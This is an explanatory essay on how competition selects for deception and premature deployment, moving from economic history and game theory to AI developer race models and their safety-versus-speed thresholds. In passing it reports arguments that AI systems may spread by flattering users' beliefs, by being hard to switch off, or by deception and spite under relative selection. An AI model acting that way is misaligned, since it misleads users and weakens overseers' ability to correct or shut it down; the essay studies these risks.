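# How competition rewards extraction and premature deployment, and keeps the rules that reward them

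## What it means for rules to select conduct

In the study of economies and societies, selection is any process by which strategies with higher payoffs become more common. Economists borrowed the term from biology to describe how strategies spread or disappear as firms go bankrupt, copy each other and learn from mistakes. Payoffs depend on the rules of competition, and in some fields those rules favour sellers who deceive customers or manufacturers who release products too early.

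The claim that competition spreads harmful conduct and then keeps it in place has three steps. The rules of a field reward a harmful strategy more than a harmless one. Rivals copy the strategy to gain the same rewards. The strategy's success then helps keep the rules in force, because the winners now have money and jobs that depend on those rules. A field can go through the first two steps and still change its rules, so the third step needs separate evidence.

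*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI developers, who may value safety but still release earlier or test less than they would like because they believe slower work would leave them behind. The paper adds that competition does not always reduce safety, because legal liability, coordination and the commercial value of a reliable product can change the outcome.

### The terms

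Rules are the laws, contracts, measures of success and customs that determine which conduct is rewarded in a given field. One such rule is a contract that pays an insurance agent a commission on every policy sold, whether or not the policy suits the buyer. In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, the economic historian Douglass North (1993) counted formal rules, informal norms and the way people enforce both as parts of one incentive structure. Enforcement matters because a ban that no inspector checks changes the incentives little. North remarked that if the structure rewards piracy, piratical organisations will come into existence.

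A payoff is what an actor gains or loses from a strategy, given what the others do. A café that opens on Sundays earns more if the café across the street stays shut.

Extraction means gaining by taking value from others instead of creating it, as when a landlord keeps a tenant's deposit without cause. Manipulation means influencing people's choices by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. A web shop manipulates its visitors if it shows them a countdown to the end of a sale that restarts whenever they reload the page. Philosophers don't agree on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) places it between rational persuasion and coercion, and describes rival accounts that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Some accounts require the influence to be hidden, but most people call nagging and guilt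 trips manipulative even though they are easy to notice. A true statement may also steer someone, as when a surgeon tells a patient about a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% fatality rate.

Premature deployment is the release of a product before its maker has finished the safety work it would have done without rivals. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, which entered service in 2017, is a likely case. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. The majority staff of the US House Transportation Committee (2020) found "tremendous financial pressure" on Boeing to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, along with serious failures at both Boeing and its regulator. These findings are not enough to meet the definition, which depends on what Boeing would have done without Airbus, and nobody can observe that directly. The same difficulty arises with any company that says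 competition forced it to act as it did.

External harm is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. Economists call it a negative externality (Helbling, *What Are Externalities?*, International Monetary Fund, 2010). For example, a nightclub's guests pay for and enjoy loud music that keeps the neighbours awake. A cheated customer suffers no external harm by this definition, because the customer was a party to the sale. The difference matters because a cheated customer can shop elsewhere next time, while the neighbours have no business to take away.

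### Where talent goes

The economist William Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, applied the first step of the claim to whole societies. He argued that every society has ingenious people who seek wealth, power and prestige, and that some of them don't care whether they add to what the society produces in getting them. In his account, the main thing that changes from one period to another is the rules that set the relative rewards for different activities, and talented people choose their activities accordingly.

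Baumol distinguished three kinds of entrepreneurship. Productive entrepreneurship brings a new good or a cheaper process. Unproductive entrepreneurship diverts existing wealth, often through the courts or political favour, which economists call rent seeking. In the twelfth century, the proprietor of a water mill sued for a ban on nearby mills that used animal or human power, and won. The ban could bring him customers without improving his mill. Destructive entrepreneurship leaves society poorer. Baumol's example is the medieval baron who made war on his neighbours for their land and castles. The barons were highly inventive, and their wars encouraged stone castles, better armour and the crossbow, so a high rate of innovation doesn't prove that the rules are steering talent well.

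Baumol's main puzzle is ancient Rome. A Roman of rank could honourably grow rich from land, moneylending or public office, but trade and industry lowered his prestige, and freed slaves did much of that work. Romans had the water mill in the first century BC, but it came into general use only in the fifth and sixth centuries AD. In medieval Europe, where milling paid well, 68 mills stood along less than a mile of the Seine in Paris by the early fourteenth century. Some historians attribute the Roman delay to the abundance of slaves. Baumol replied that slaves cost money to keep, so an owner who wanted wealth would have gained by replacing them with water power. He conceded, however, that Roman landowners may simply have been poor managers.

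Baumol acknowledged that none of this proves his case, since history has no controlled experiments and historians dispute many of the episodes. The evidence is a correlation, though a striking one, and it bears on the first step far more than on the last. Baumol thought rules were easier to change than ambitions. His example was the Statute of Monopolies of 1624, in which the English Parliament restricted royal grants of monopoly. He assumed a society that already valued growth, and left open why a society would come to want such a change.

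In his lecture, North partly fills that gap by arguing that political institutions are stable only if organisations with a stake in their survival support them. If he is right, rules that reward extraction will tend to create their own defenders, but so will rules that reward honest trade. His argument alone doesn't show which kind will last longer.

### Two sellers

A harmful strategy can earn each person more whatever the others do, yet leave them all worse off if everyone adopts it. Suppose two used-car dealers work on the same street. If both describe their cars honestly, each earns $10,000 a month. If only one hides faults, that dealer earns $14,000 and the honest one earns $7,000. If both hide faults, the street gets a bad reputation, fewer buyers come, and each dealer earns $9,000. Each dealer who hides faults also costs customers $5,000 a month.

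| Outcome | One dealer | The other dealer | Customers | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| One deceives | 14 | 7 | −5 | 16 |
| Both deceive | 9 | 9 | −10 | 8 |

A dealer earns 14 by deceiving and 10 by being honest if the rival is honest, and 9 by deceiving and 7 by being honest if the rival deceives. Deceiving earns more either way, so a dealer who looks only at earnings will deceive without needing to guess the rival's plans. The rival faces the same figures, so both deceive and earn 9 each, when they could have earned 10 each by being honest.

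Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives the general form as T > R > P > S, where T (temptation) is the payoff for defecting alone (here 14), R (reward) is the payoff when both cooperate (10), P (punishment) is the payoff when both defect (9), and S (sucker) is the payoff for cooperating alone (7).

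This reasoning does not include the customers' loss, so the dealers would make the same choice if each deception cost customers 50 instead of 5. When both deceive, the customers lose 10, and the dealers also earn 2 less in total than they would if both were honest.

The dealers' joint earnings are highest when exactly one of them deceives, at 21 a month against 20 when both are honest. If they took turns deceiving, each would average 10.5 a month. If each deceived at random one month in four, without coordinating, each would average 10.125. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a dilemma "pure" only when no such mixture beats full cooperation for both players, so this one is impure. Honesty from both dealers is the best outcome only if the customers' losses are counted, and a bargain between the dealers alone might well leave those losses out.

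The outcome changes if a court makes every deceiver repay the 5. Deceiving then brings 9 against an honest rival, where honesty brings 10, and 4 against a deceiver, where honesty brings 7. Both dealers become honest, though their characters have not changed. But if the court catches only half the cases, a deceiver repays 2.5 on average. Deceiving then brings 11.5 against an honest rival, which is more than honesty brings, but 6.5 against another deceiver, which is less. The likely result is one dishonest dealer and one honest one. The statute is the same in both cases, which is why North's list has to include enforcement.

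### Three routes of selection

The dealers so far have calculated, but they don't need to. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Armen Alchian (1950) argued that an economy selects conduct by its results, regardless of the motives or reasoning behind it. In his illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, and an onlooker might think they had planned ahead.

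When less profitable firms fail, dishonesty can become more common even if no dealer changes his ways. Suppose each dealer on a street needs to earn 8 a month to cover the rent. An honest dealer facing a deceiver earns 7 and closes, which leaves a larger share of dishonest dealers on the street. Baumol similarly argued that even if the Statute of Monopolies converted no seeker of royal favours to useful work, it could have had the same effect by driving more of them out of business.

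Imitation requires survivors to watch each other. Alchian thought firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, because the future is uncertain and following a known success spares them a decision they might have to defend. The honest dealer sees his neighbour earning 14 and starts hiding faults too. His payoff rises from 7 to 9, but neither dealer now earns 14. Modellers can describe this with an equation in which the chance of copying rises with the gap in payoffs.

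A dealer who learns by trial and error doesn't even need to watch his rival. He hides a fault one month, sees his earnings rise from 10 to 14, and keeps doing it. His rival then tries it and goes from 7 to 9. Going back is harder, because a dealer who tries honesty on his own drops from 9 to 7 and gives it up. Alchian compared the problem to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can crawl to the top of its own rock but may have to climb down before it can reach the top of the mound. The dealers are stuck at 9 in much the same way, and they get back to 10 only if both become honest at once.

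Some long-lived firms may have survived only by luck. Alchian illustrated this with a thought experiment borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins and each pair stops once its players are level again. After ten years of eight-hour days, at a toss a second, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A deceptive firm's prosperity is therefore weak evidence that the rules selected deception. Comparing it with honest rivals under the same rules would provide stronger evidence.

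Selection also differs from competitive pressure. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that competitive pressure can exist where nobody is able to adapt, in which case conduct doesn't change. The paper describes two levels of selection for AI systems. Training gradually adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score on a set objective. Developers, consumers and regulators then influence which finished models people use, copy or ban.

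### Unwanted and unknown

Neither dealer wants the customers to lose money, but both know they will. People often call such a result "unintended", which can wrongly suggest that nobody foresaw it. A doctor who prescribes a drug with known side effects also expects them without wanting them.

Selection can spread harmful conduct whether or not people know it is harmful. A dealer who has never thought of checking brakes has lower costs than one who checks them, so he may undercut him and grow, and he might never connect the habit with accidents years later. Telling him about the danger could be enough to change his conduct. Information does much less where everybody already knows the risk, because the payoffs are the same after the warning as before it. The AI developers in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* are closer to this second case, because they value safety and accept the risk anyway.

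### Four positions

People take roughly four positions on the three-step claim. The most pessimistic accepts all of it, holding that selection produces harm that none of the competitors wants and that its results preserve the rules that produced the harm. Defenders of markets reply that deception and haste are usually bad business, since customers leave, courts award damages and a reputation takes years to rebuild. A third view explains the outcome by power instead of selection. It holds, as North did of formal rules, that those with the bargaining power to make the rules make them in their own interest. The fourth is that competitors can agree on better rules and keep to them, which North thought most likely when a few players deal with each other repeatedly and know each other's record.

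## The case that selection produces harm nobody wants

A plant beside a building spreads toward the sunny side as if it wanted to be there, because the leaves that happen to get more sun grow faster. Alchian thought markets work in a similar way: "Those who realize positive profits are the survivors; those who suffer losses disappear."

Suppose wages rise, and every factory owner in a survey truthfully answers that he has not changed the size of his workforce. The average factory still ends up with fewer workers per machine, because factories that already used more machinery and fewer workers now have lower costs than the rest, and more of them survive. The same argument applies to factories that dump their waste in a river, if dumping costs less than treatment and nobody fines them.

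According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a history of Alchian's article, evolutionary economists credit the article with reviving their approach, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of the assumption that firms maximise profits. Alchian did not mean his argument as a warning, and pessimists have to add the premise that harmful conduct is often more profitable. His standard for survival is also fairly mild. A firm needs to make some profit, not the highest possible profit, and it does so by outperforming its actual rivals, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone is loafing. A decent firm can therefore last for years among sluggish competitors, but it gets into trouble when one of them finds a cheaper and more harmful method.

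### What the contest does not reward

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave the pessimistic view its best-known form in his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is a god to whom people in the Bible sacrificed their children, and Alexander uses the name for competition that nobody controls. He describes a contest that rewards one thing, in which somebody finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else that people value. Those who make the trade get ahead, and the others must follow or drop out. Once everyone still competing has made the trade, nobody has an advantage any more, and they have all lost what they gave up.

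One of his examples is a coffee plantation in Ethiopia that sells to Americans. The owner can't lower quality much, because the Americans would stop buying, or wages much, because the workers would leave. Then the growers discover a pesticide that increases the harvest but makes coffee drinkers ill without their knowing about it. A plantation that refuses to use it now has higher costs than its neighbours. Competition served the customers fairly well as long as they could tell what they were buying.

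Alexander lists four things that hold the process back. When resources are plentiful, people can do things that give them no competitive advantage. Bodies have limits, so a slave owner who starves his slaves gets less work out of them. Firms have to please customers, and politicians have to please voters. People can also coordinate, through laws or customs that punish anyone who doesn't cooperate. Alexander expected new technology to weaken the first three, and he doubted that coordination would keep up.

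Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on another blog, calls the essay too pessimistic because it seems to assume that people are 100% selfish. The reply argues that assuming 95% would be enough to change the conclusion. We can test this with the two used-car dealers. Suppose each dealer gives his customers' losses 5% of the weight he gives his own earnings. Hiding faults costs customers $5,000 a month, which he counts as $250, and earns him at least $2,000 more than honesty would, so he still deceives them. But if the hidden faults were bad brakes that cost customers $100,000 a month, he would count $5,000 against a gain of at most $4,000, and he would be honest whatever his rival did.

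So even a little decency can stop someone from causing a large harm for a small profit. Decency helps less when competition drives decent people out of business, as it did the honest dealer who could no longer cover his rent.

### When selection applies

Hendrycks (2023) applied the argument to AI systems in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, using the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Members of a population must differ (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). None of these conditions requires genes, so they can also apply to ideas, products or software.

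Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection. Armies, companies and private users want different things from AI, so there will be many different systems. Traits can persist without systems reproducing, because developers reuse code, training data and designs that worked before, and imitate their rivals' products. TikTok's competitors, for example, started pushing short, addictive videos of their own. Some systems will also attract more users than others.

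Useful traits could spread, but Hendrycks thinks that merely seeming useful would also help a system spread. Developers reward models for answers that people judge to be right, so a model can do well by telling people what they already believe. A system that is hard to switch off will also tend to last longer. Hendrycks concludes that making some AI systems safe is not enough, because less scrupulous ones could outcompete them.

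The three conditions imply that something will spread, but not that it will be harmful. In one of Hendrycks's own examples, selection and imitation gave users a safer browser. Internet Explorer had the advantage of Microsoft's monopoly, but people abandoned it because they could tell it was slow, unstable and insecure. Microsoft then built its successor, Edge, on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

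His evidence that competition has made AI less safe comes from the history of the field. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Developers later moved to deep learning, in which a system learns from examples or practice and its makers often can't explain its decisions. Hendrycks sees this as developers giving up safety for performance. That is probably right, but the newer systems could also do far more. Many users might have accepted the trade if asked, whereas the coffee drinkers would hardly have agreed to the pesticide.

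*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that if developers choose AI systems by how well they do relative to others, they could favour aggression, deception or spite, because one system's loss becomes another's gain. The paper also describes an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in which groups of AI agents played a repeated game where each agent had an incentive to put its own interest before the group's. Later generations could inherit the strategies of successful players. Groups running on the model Claude kept cooperating about 80 to 90% of the time. With GPT-4, cooperation started at around 70% and declined, and with Gemini it was often below 60%. The rules were the same for all the models, so the outcome of selection seems to depend on the agents' initial dispositions as well as on what selection rewards. However, these models are now old, and the experimenters ran only five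 trials with each.

### Scientists who never cheat

One participant at a 2015 meeting on the reliability of medical research summed up the problem as "Poor methods get results." Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The Natural Selection of Bad Science*, built a computer simulation to test whether methods could get worse even if no scientist cheated or tried to game the system.

The simulation contains 100 laboratories. Each has a power, which is its chance of detecting a real effect. Each also puts some effort, on a scale from 1 to 100, into avoiding false positives, which are reports of an effect that doesn't exist. Some laboratories also spend part of their time on replication, repeating published studies to see whether the results hold up.

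Careful work takes longer. In each round, a laboratory with effort *e* starts a new study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 × log₁₀ e

and its false positive rate, for a given power *W*, is

α = W / (1 + (1 − W) × e)

All laboratories begin with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false positive rate of 5%. One new hypothesis in ten is true. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones, and each such paper earns its laboratory one point.

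These figures are enough to work out what carelessness is worth to a laboratory that only tests new hypotheses.

| Effort | Studies per 100 rounds | False positive rate | Papers per 100 rounds | False papers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 62.5 | 5% | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| 15 | 76.5 | 20% | 19.9 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 67% | 68 | 60 |

The most careless laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as the careful one. It also publishes more true results, 8 compared with 5, because it runs more studies and, under the model's assumptions, is no more likely to miss real effects. The harm is that its readers have to find those 8 among 60 false ones.

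At the end of each round, the program draws ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest. It then draws ten again, and the one with the most points founds a new laboratory. The new laboratory inherits its parent's methods, with an occasional small random change, and no laboratory ever decides to lower its standards.

Smaldino and McElreath first held effort fixed and let power change. Power rose until laboratories confirmed every hypothesis they tested, true or false. The researchers admit that no real scientist could get away with this. They then fixed power, as a strict institution might, and let effort change. Effort fell, and the share of false results in the literature rose.

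### Why checking did not help

Replication did not stop effort from collapsing in the simulation, even under generous assumptions. Journals published every replication, and each one earned the laboratory that ran it half a point. A laboratory gained a tenth of a point when another confirmed its result and lost 100 points when a replication of its result failed. At first, 1% of studies were replications, and laboratories could evolve to do more. The share rose slowly to about 8%.

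The points help explain this. At the start, a careful laboratory's study of a new hypothesis has a one-in-eight chance of publication, so it earns 0.125 points on average, while a replication always earns 0.5. As laboratories become more careless, the average for a new study rises, reaching 0.68 at the lowest level of effort, and replication loses its advantage.

Smaldino and McElreath next fixed the share of replications at 25% and then at 50%. Effort fell more slowly but still ended up near its minimum. To find out why, they built a simpler version in which nothing evolved, with half the laboratories at an effort of 75 and half at 15. With enough replication, the careful laboratories earned more on average, but the very highest scores still went to careless laboratories that had escaped a failed replication by luck. In the full model, only the best of ten laboratories founds a new one,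 so the lucky few passed on their methods and average earnings made little difference.

The result therefore depends on how much more a field rewards its top performers than everyone else. Heavy penalties fail in the simulation because most of the winners were never penalized. The same penalties might work in a profession where people with ordinary records also get to train successors.

Another simulation, in *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020), had a more hopeful result. It let laboratories spend effort on theory to pick hypotheses that were more likely to be true. High effort then evolved again, and false positives fell to the lowest level technically possible, even without replication. The decline that competition for publications caused in the first model therefore depends partly on whether laboratories have an honest way to get more positive results.

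The evidence from real laboratories is suggestive but limited. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, a study had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect. That figure did not improve over the period, although the psychologist Jacob Cohen had warned of the problem in a widely cited 1962 paper. Meanwhile, competition for jobs got harder. Evolutionary biologists hired by the French research agency CNRS had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013.

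Cohen's warning failed, which fits the idea that information changes little when the rewards stay the same. But the model predicts a decline, and the reviews found no change, which could also come from habit or the cost of large studies. Smaldino and McElreath concede that they can't distinguish selection from deliberate career planning from the data. They also point out that many scientists still do rigorous work, partly because careers depend on more than the number of papers.

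### A few companies that rarely fail

The simulation ran for a million rounds and replaced one laboratory in each, or about 10,000 laboratory lifetimes. By contrast, there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and they rarely go out of business because investors can fund a promising company through years of losses. If selection worked only by replacing careful developers with careless ones, it would barely begin. With so few companies, luck could also decide which ones survive.

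That leaves trial and error, and imitation. Alchian doubted that a firm could learn much by trial and error when conditions keep changing, because it can't compare this year's result with last year's. His doubt seems well founded in AI, where a new model may face different rivals within months. Imitation is then the most plausible route, and also the one formal models of an AI race use.

Imitation also has a weakness, because firms can copy only what they see or guess. Outsiders can see that a rival released its model in March, but they usually can't see which tests it skipped to do so. A developer that wants to match the date may skip different tests or find a faster way to run them all. Early release could therefore spread more easily than careless testing, though it does put pressure on firms to test less carefully. Alchian noted that firms sometimes innovate by accident when they copy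 a success imperfectly, and those innovations need not be harmful.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also treats the speed of imitation, which it calls the intensity of selection, as crucial for predicting outcomes. Researchers can measure it, but the result usually applies only to the group they studied, so they would learn little about AI companies from students playing a laboratory game.

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter (1982) treated a firm's routines as the equivalent of genes, which offers a way to apply selection even when there are few companies. A routine is any regular way of doing things, from ordering stock to deciding how much to spend on research. Employees follow it without deciding afresh each time, and new employees learn it from old ones, so it can outlast the people who invented it and give selection something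 lasting to act on. A company can also drop one routine and keep the rest, so a practice can disappear while every company survives.

Routines can also spread without imitation, because profitable firms grow. Suppose two AI developers each have half the market, and one tests its models for eight weeks before release and the other for two. If the faster one wins new customers until it has 80% of the market, the share of users whose model was tested for two weeks rises from 50% to 80%. Neither company has failed, copied the other or changed its procedures.

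Nelson and Winter also stressed that many routines rest on unwritten skills, which makes them hard for outsiders to copy. This could favour carelessness, because a developer needs people who know how to run a testing programme before it can copy a rival's, but it needs no special skill to cancel its own.

Their account answers the objection about numbers, but it doesn't show that companies gain by rushing. Routines can also slow a decline in standards as well as spread it. A company with an established testing procedure, and staff whose job is to carry it out, may keep it for years after its rivals have dropped theirs.

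## A race model in which skipping safety work spreads by imitation

A mathematical model can show when a race rewards skipping safety work, although the answer depends on the model's assumptions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses how much safety work to do, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI either works or causes a disaster. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

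A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, so at an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The three researchers then looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They suggest that real teams might get there gradually if each keeps cutting its safety work a little in response to the others' cuts.

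Their formulas give these chances of disaster when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Carelessness harms a team only if that team wins. With five teams, each wins less often, so each has less to lose by cutting corners. Enmity between teams raises the risk because it makes beating a rival more valuable.

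More surprisingly, the risk rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak. If they know everyone's, the leader takes risks whenever the second team is close behind, even if both are strong.

Both patterns have exceptions. For example, when teams know only their own capability, capabilities range up to 6, and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team seldom wins against four others.

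In this model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a small lead only improves the odds of winning. Skipping safety work then helps a competitor less, and the risk usually falls. It also becomes safer for competitors to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own, unless small leads still decide the race. One of the paper's historical examples is the missile race of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

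### Safe and unsafe developers

The teams in these two models work out their best choice. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, instead modelled a population of 100 AI developers who race each other in pairs and sometimes copy a more successful developer.

Two developers race to complete *W* steps. A SAFE developer completes one step per round and pays a cost *c* for its safety work. An UNSAFE developer pays nothing and completes *s* steps per round, where *s* is greater than 1. In every round the two share a market worth *b* in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a prize *B*, and they split it if they finish together. An UNSAFE developer has a probability *p* of losing everything it has earned, including the prize. Han and colleagues also include a chance that somebody catches unsafe work during a round, which is set to zero here.

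The table shows each developer's average payoff per round, first as a formula and then with *b* = 4, *c* = 1, *s* = 1.5, *B* = 10,000 and *W* = 100.

| Developer | Rival | Formula | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | 51 |
| Safe | Unsafe | b/(s + 1) − c | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | Safe | (1 − p) × (sB/W + sb/(s + 1)) | 152.4 × (1 − p) |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | (1 − p) × (sB/(2W) + b/2) | 77 × (1 − p) |

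Two safe developers split the prize after 100 rounds, so each gets 50 a round from the prize and 2 from sales, and spends 1 on safety work. A safe developer with an unsafe rival loses the race, so it gets only 1.6 a round from its smaller share of sales and still spends 1 on safety work. The unsafe rival wins the whole prize in 67 rounds, which gives it 150 a round, plus 2.4 from sales. Two unsafe developers split the prize after 67 rounds, so each gets 75 a round from the prize and 2 from sales.

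If *p* is 0.6, a developer facing a safe rival earns 61 by skipping safety work and 51 by doing it. Against an unsafe rival, it earns 30.8 by skipping the work and 0.6 by doing it. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one the two used-car dealers face.

### How developers copy each other

From time to time a developer compares its payoff with that of another developer picked at random. The chance that it copies the other's strategy is

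1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff difference))

where the payoff difference is the other developer's payoff minus its own, and exp(*x*) is the number 2.718… raised to the power *x*. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, took this equation from statistical physics to describe how strategies spread through small populations.

The intensity of selection, β, is how strongly developers respond to a difference in payoffs. If another developer earns 10 more, the chance of copying it is 50% when β is 0, about 52% when β is 0.01, 73% when β is 0.1 and almost 100% when β is 1. Han and colleagues mostly use 0.1. At that value, a developer that earns 10 more than another still has a 27% chance of copying it, so a strategy that earns less can sometimes spread by luck. The right value depends on the units of payoff and on who is playing. In *Falling Behind Drives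 Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) fitted a related model to a game with human players and got the best match at 0.01, where copying is fairly random.

Suppose again that *p* is 0.6 and that one developer in a safe population starts skipping safety work. It earns 61 while the others earn about 50.5, so a safe developer that compares its payoff with the unsafe one's has a 74% chance of copying it. Payoffs fall as the practice spreads, and once everyone has switched, each developer earns 30.8. If a single developer then went back to safety work, it would earn 0.6, and an unsafe developer that compared payoffs with it would have only about a 5% chance of copying it.

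### The dilemma zone

Two safe developers earn 51 each, and two unsafe ones earn 77 × (1 − *p*) each. Developers are therefore better off all being safe when *p* exceeds 1 − 51/77, or about 0.34.

Imitation favours safety only at a much higher risk. Han and colleagues compare how likely a single unsafe developer's strategy is to take over a safe population with how likely a single safe developer's strategy is to take over an unsafe one. In a large population, the strategy that earns more when half the developers follow each is more likely to take over. With that split, safe developers average (51 + 0.6)/2, or 25.8, and unsafe ones average 114.7 × (1 − *p*). Safe developers therefore earn more only when *p* is above about 0.78.

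When the prize is much larger than the sales and costs, the two thresholds are approximately

1 − 1/s  and  1 − 1/(3s)

which gives 0.33 and 0.78 at a speed of 1.5, very close to the worked figures. The 3 reflects how the prize is divided. An unsafe developer wins all of it against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one. A safe developer wins half against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, so over the two races it gets a third as much.

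Han and colleagues call the range between the thresholds the dilemma zone, because developers would earn more if they were all safe but imitation leads them to be unsafe. Above a *p* of about 0.67, an unsafe developer no longer earns more when everyone else is safe, so the outcome depends on how many are already safe. The share of safe developers needed for safety to spread falls from about 81% at 0.7 to about 17% at 0.9, with no abrupt change at 0.78.

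A developer could also start safe and then copy whatever its rival did in the previous round. Such retaliation often protects cooperation in repeated games, but here it lowers the upper threshold only from about 0.78 to 0.77. By the time the developer reacts, its rival is half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize.

More developers in each race make the zone wider. With five, the upper threshold rises to 0.94 and the lower one stays at 0.33. One unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

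### When haste pays everyone

If *p* is only 0.1, two unsafe developers earn 69.3 each and two safe ones still earn 51. Imitation makes everyone skip safety work, and they all earn more as a result. Han and colleagues call the range below the first threshold the innovation zone and warn that forcing developers to be safe there would lower social welfare. They use "social welfare" to mean the developers' average payoff.

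This result depends on counting earnings per round. Two unsafe developers share the same 10,000 as two safe ones, but after 67 rounds instead of 100. If they cared only about total earnings from the race, each would expect 5,100 when both are safe and 5,133 × (1 − *p*) when both are unsafe. Both being safe would then be better at any *p* above 0.7%, and the innovation zone would almost disappear. Developers do have reasons to care about time, since a company that finishes early can start on its next product, but the case for haste at low risk depends on how strong those reasons are.

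The thresholds are also high for a risk to a company's own survival. A *p* of 0.34 means about a one in three chance of losing everything, which few boards would knowingly accept. If developers think their own ruin is unlikely, most real races may fall in the innovation zone when judged by the developers' payoffs alone. This would be hard to check because, as Han (2023) notes in *Evolutionary game theory*, data on the risks and gains are usually missing early in development, when a regulator would need them.

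### One prize and two strategies

Skipping safety work can spread even when it makes a developer only 10% faster. In that case, developers are better off if they all do safety work once *p* exceeds 0.09, but imitation still favours skipping it until *p* reaches 0.70. The dilemma zone is wider than before because even a tiny lead wins the whole prize.

The result changes a great deal if the developers share the prize, dividing the 10,000 in proportion to their speeds when the faster one finishes. At a speed of 1.5, a safe developer with an unsafe rival then earns 60.6 a round instead of 0.6, and the rival earns 92.4 × (1 − *p*). Imitation starts to favour safety when *p* is about 0.34, the same point at which the developers are better off safe. Some unsafe developers could persist until *p* reaches about 0.45, but most of the dilemma zone is gone. The model's pessimistic result therefore depends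 heavily on the winner taking everything. Several companies sell competing AI models today, which looks more like sharing the prize, though a developer that expects a single winner later may still behave as if the winner will take everything.

The prize also matters less when it is far away. If the race takes a million steps, the prize adds only about a hundredth of a point per round, so sales decide the outcome. Developers are then better off being safe when *p* is above 0.5. Those that copy their rival's last move have time to retaliate, and by Han and colleagues' formula they beat unsafe developers when *p* is above 0.25. Between 0.25 and 0.5, imitation would make developers more careful than is good for their earnings, so Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk in long races.

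But their formula spares the retaliating developers any risk of disaster, even though they skip safety work from the second round on. If they ran the same risk as their rivals, they would win only above 0.5, and the excess of caution would vanish. (It could still arise if somebody regularly caught unsafe developers.)

Real developers can also do part of their safety work, as the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* do. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) let firms divide their resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. If more firms share the same total resources, they spend more of them on speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. In a large enough market, firms race even though they can expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. A dangerous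 race therefore doesn't require an all-or-nothing choice. However, Han and colleagues give safe developers no way to become faster, so nobody in their model can win by finding a quicker way to run the same tests.

### Who bears the disaster

In the model so far, a disaster ruins only the developer that skipped safety work. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which the safe rival loses some or all of its payoff. When the prize is close, the thresholds hardly change, because a safe developer that has lost the race has only 0.6 a round left to lose. Unsafe developers also have no new reason for caution, since their own payoffs are the same as before. Imitation depends on differences in payoff, and a loss that falls equally on everyone doesn't change those differences.

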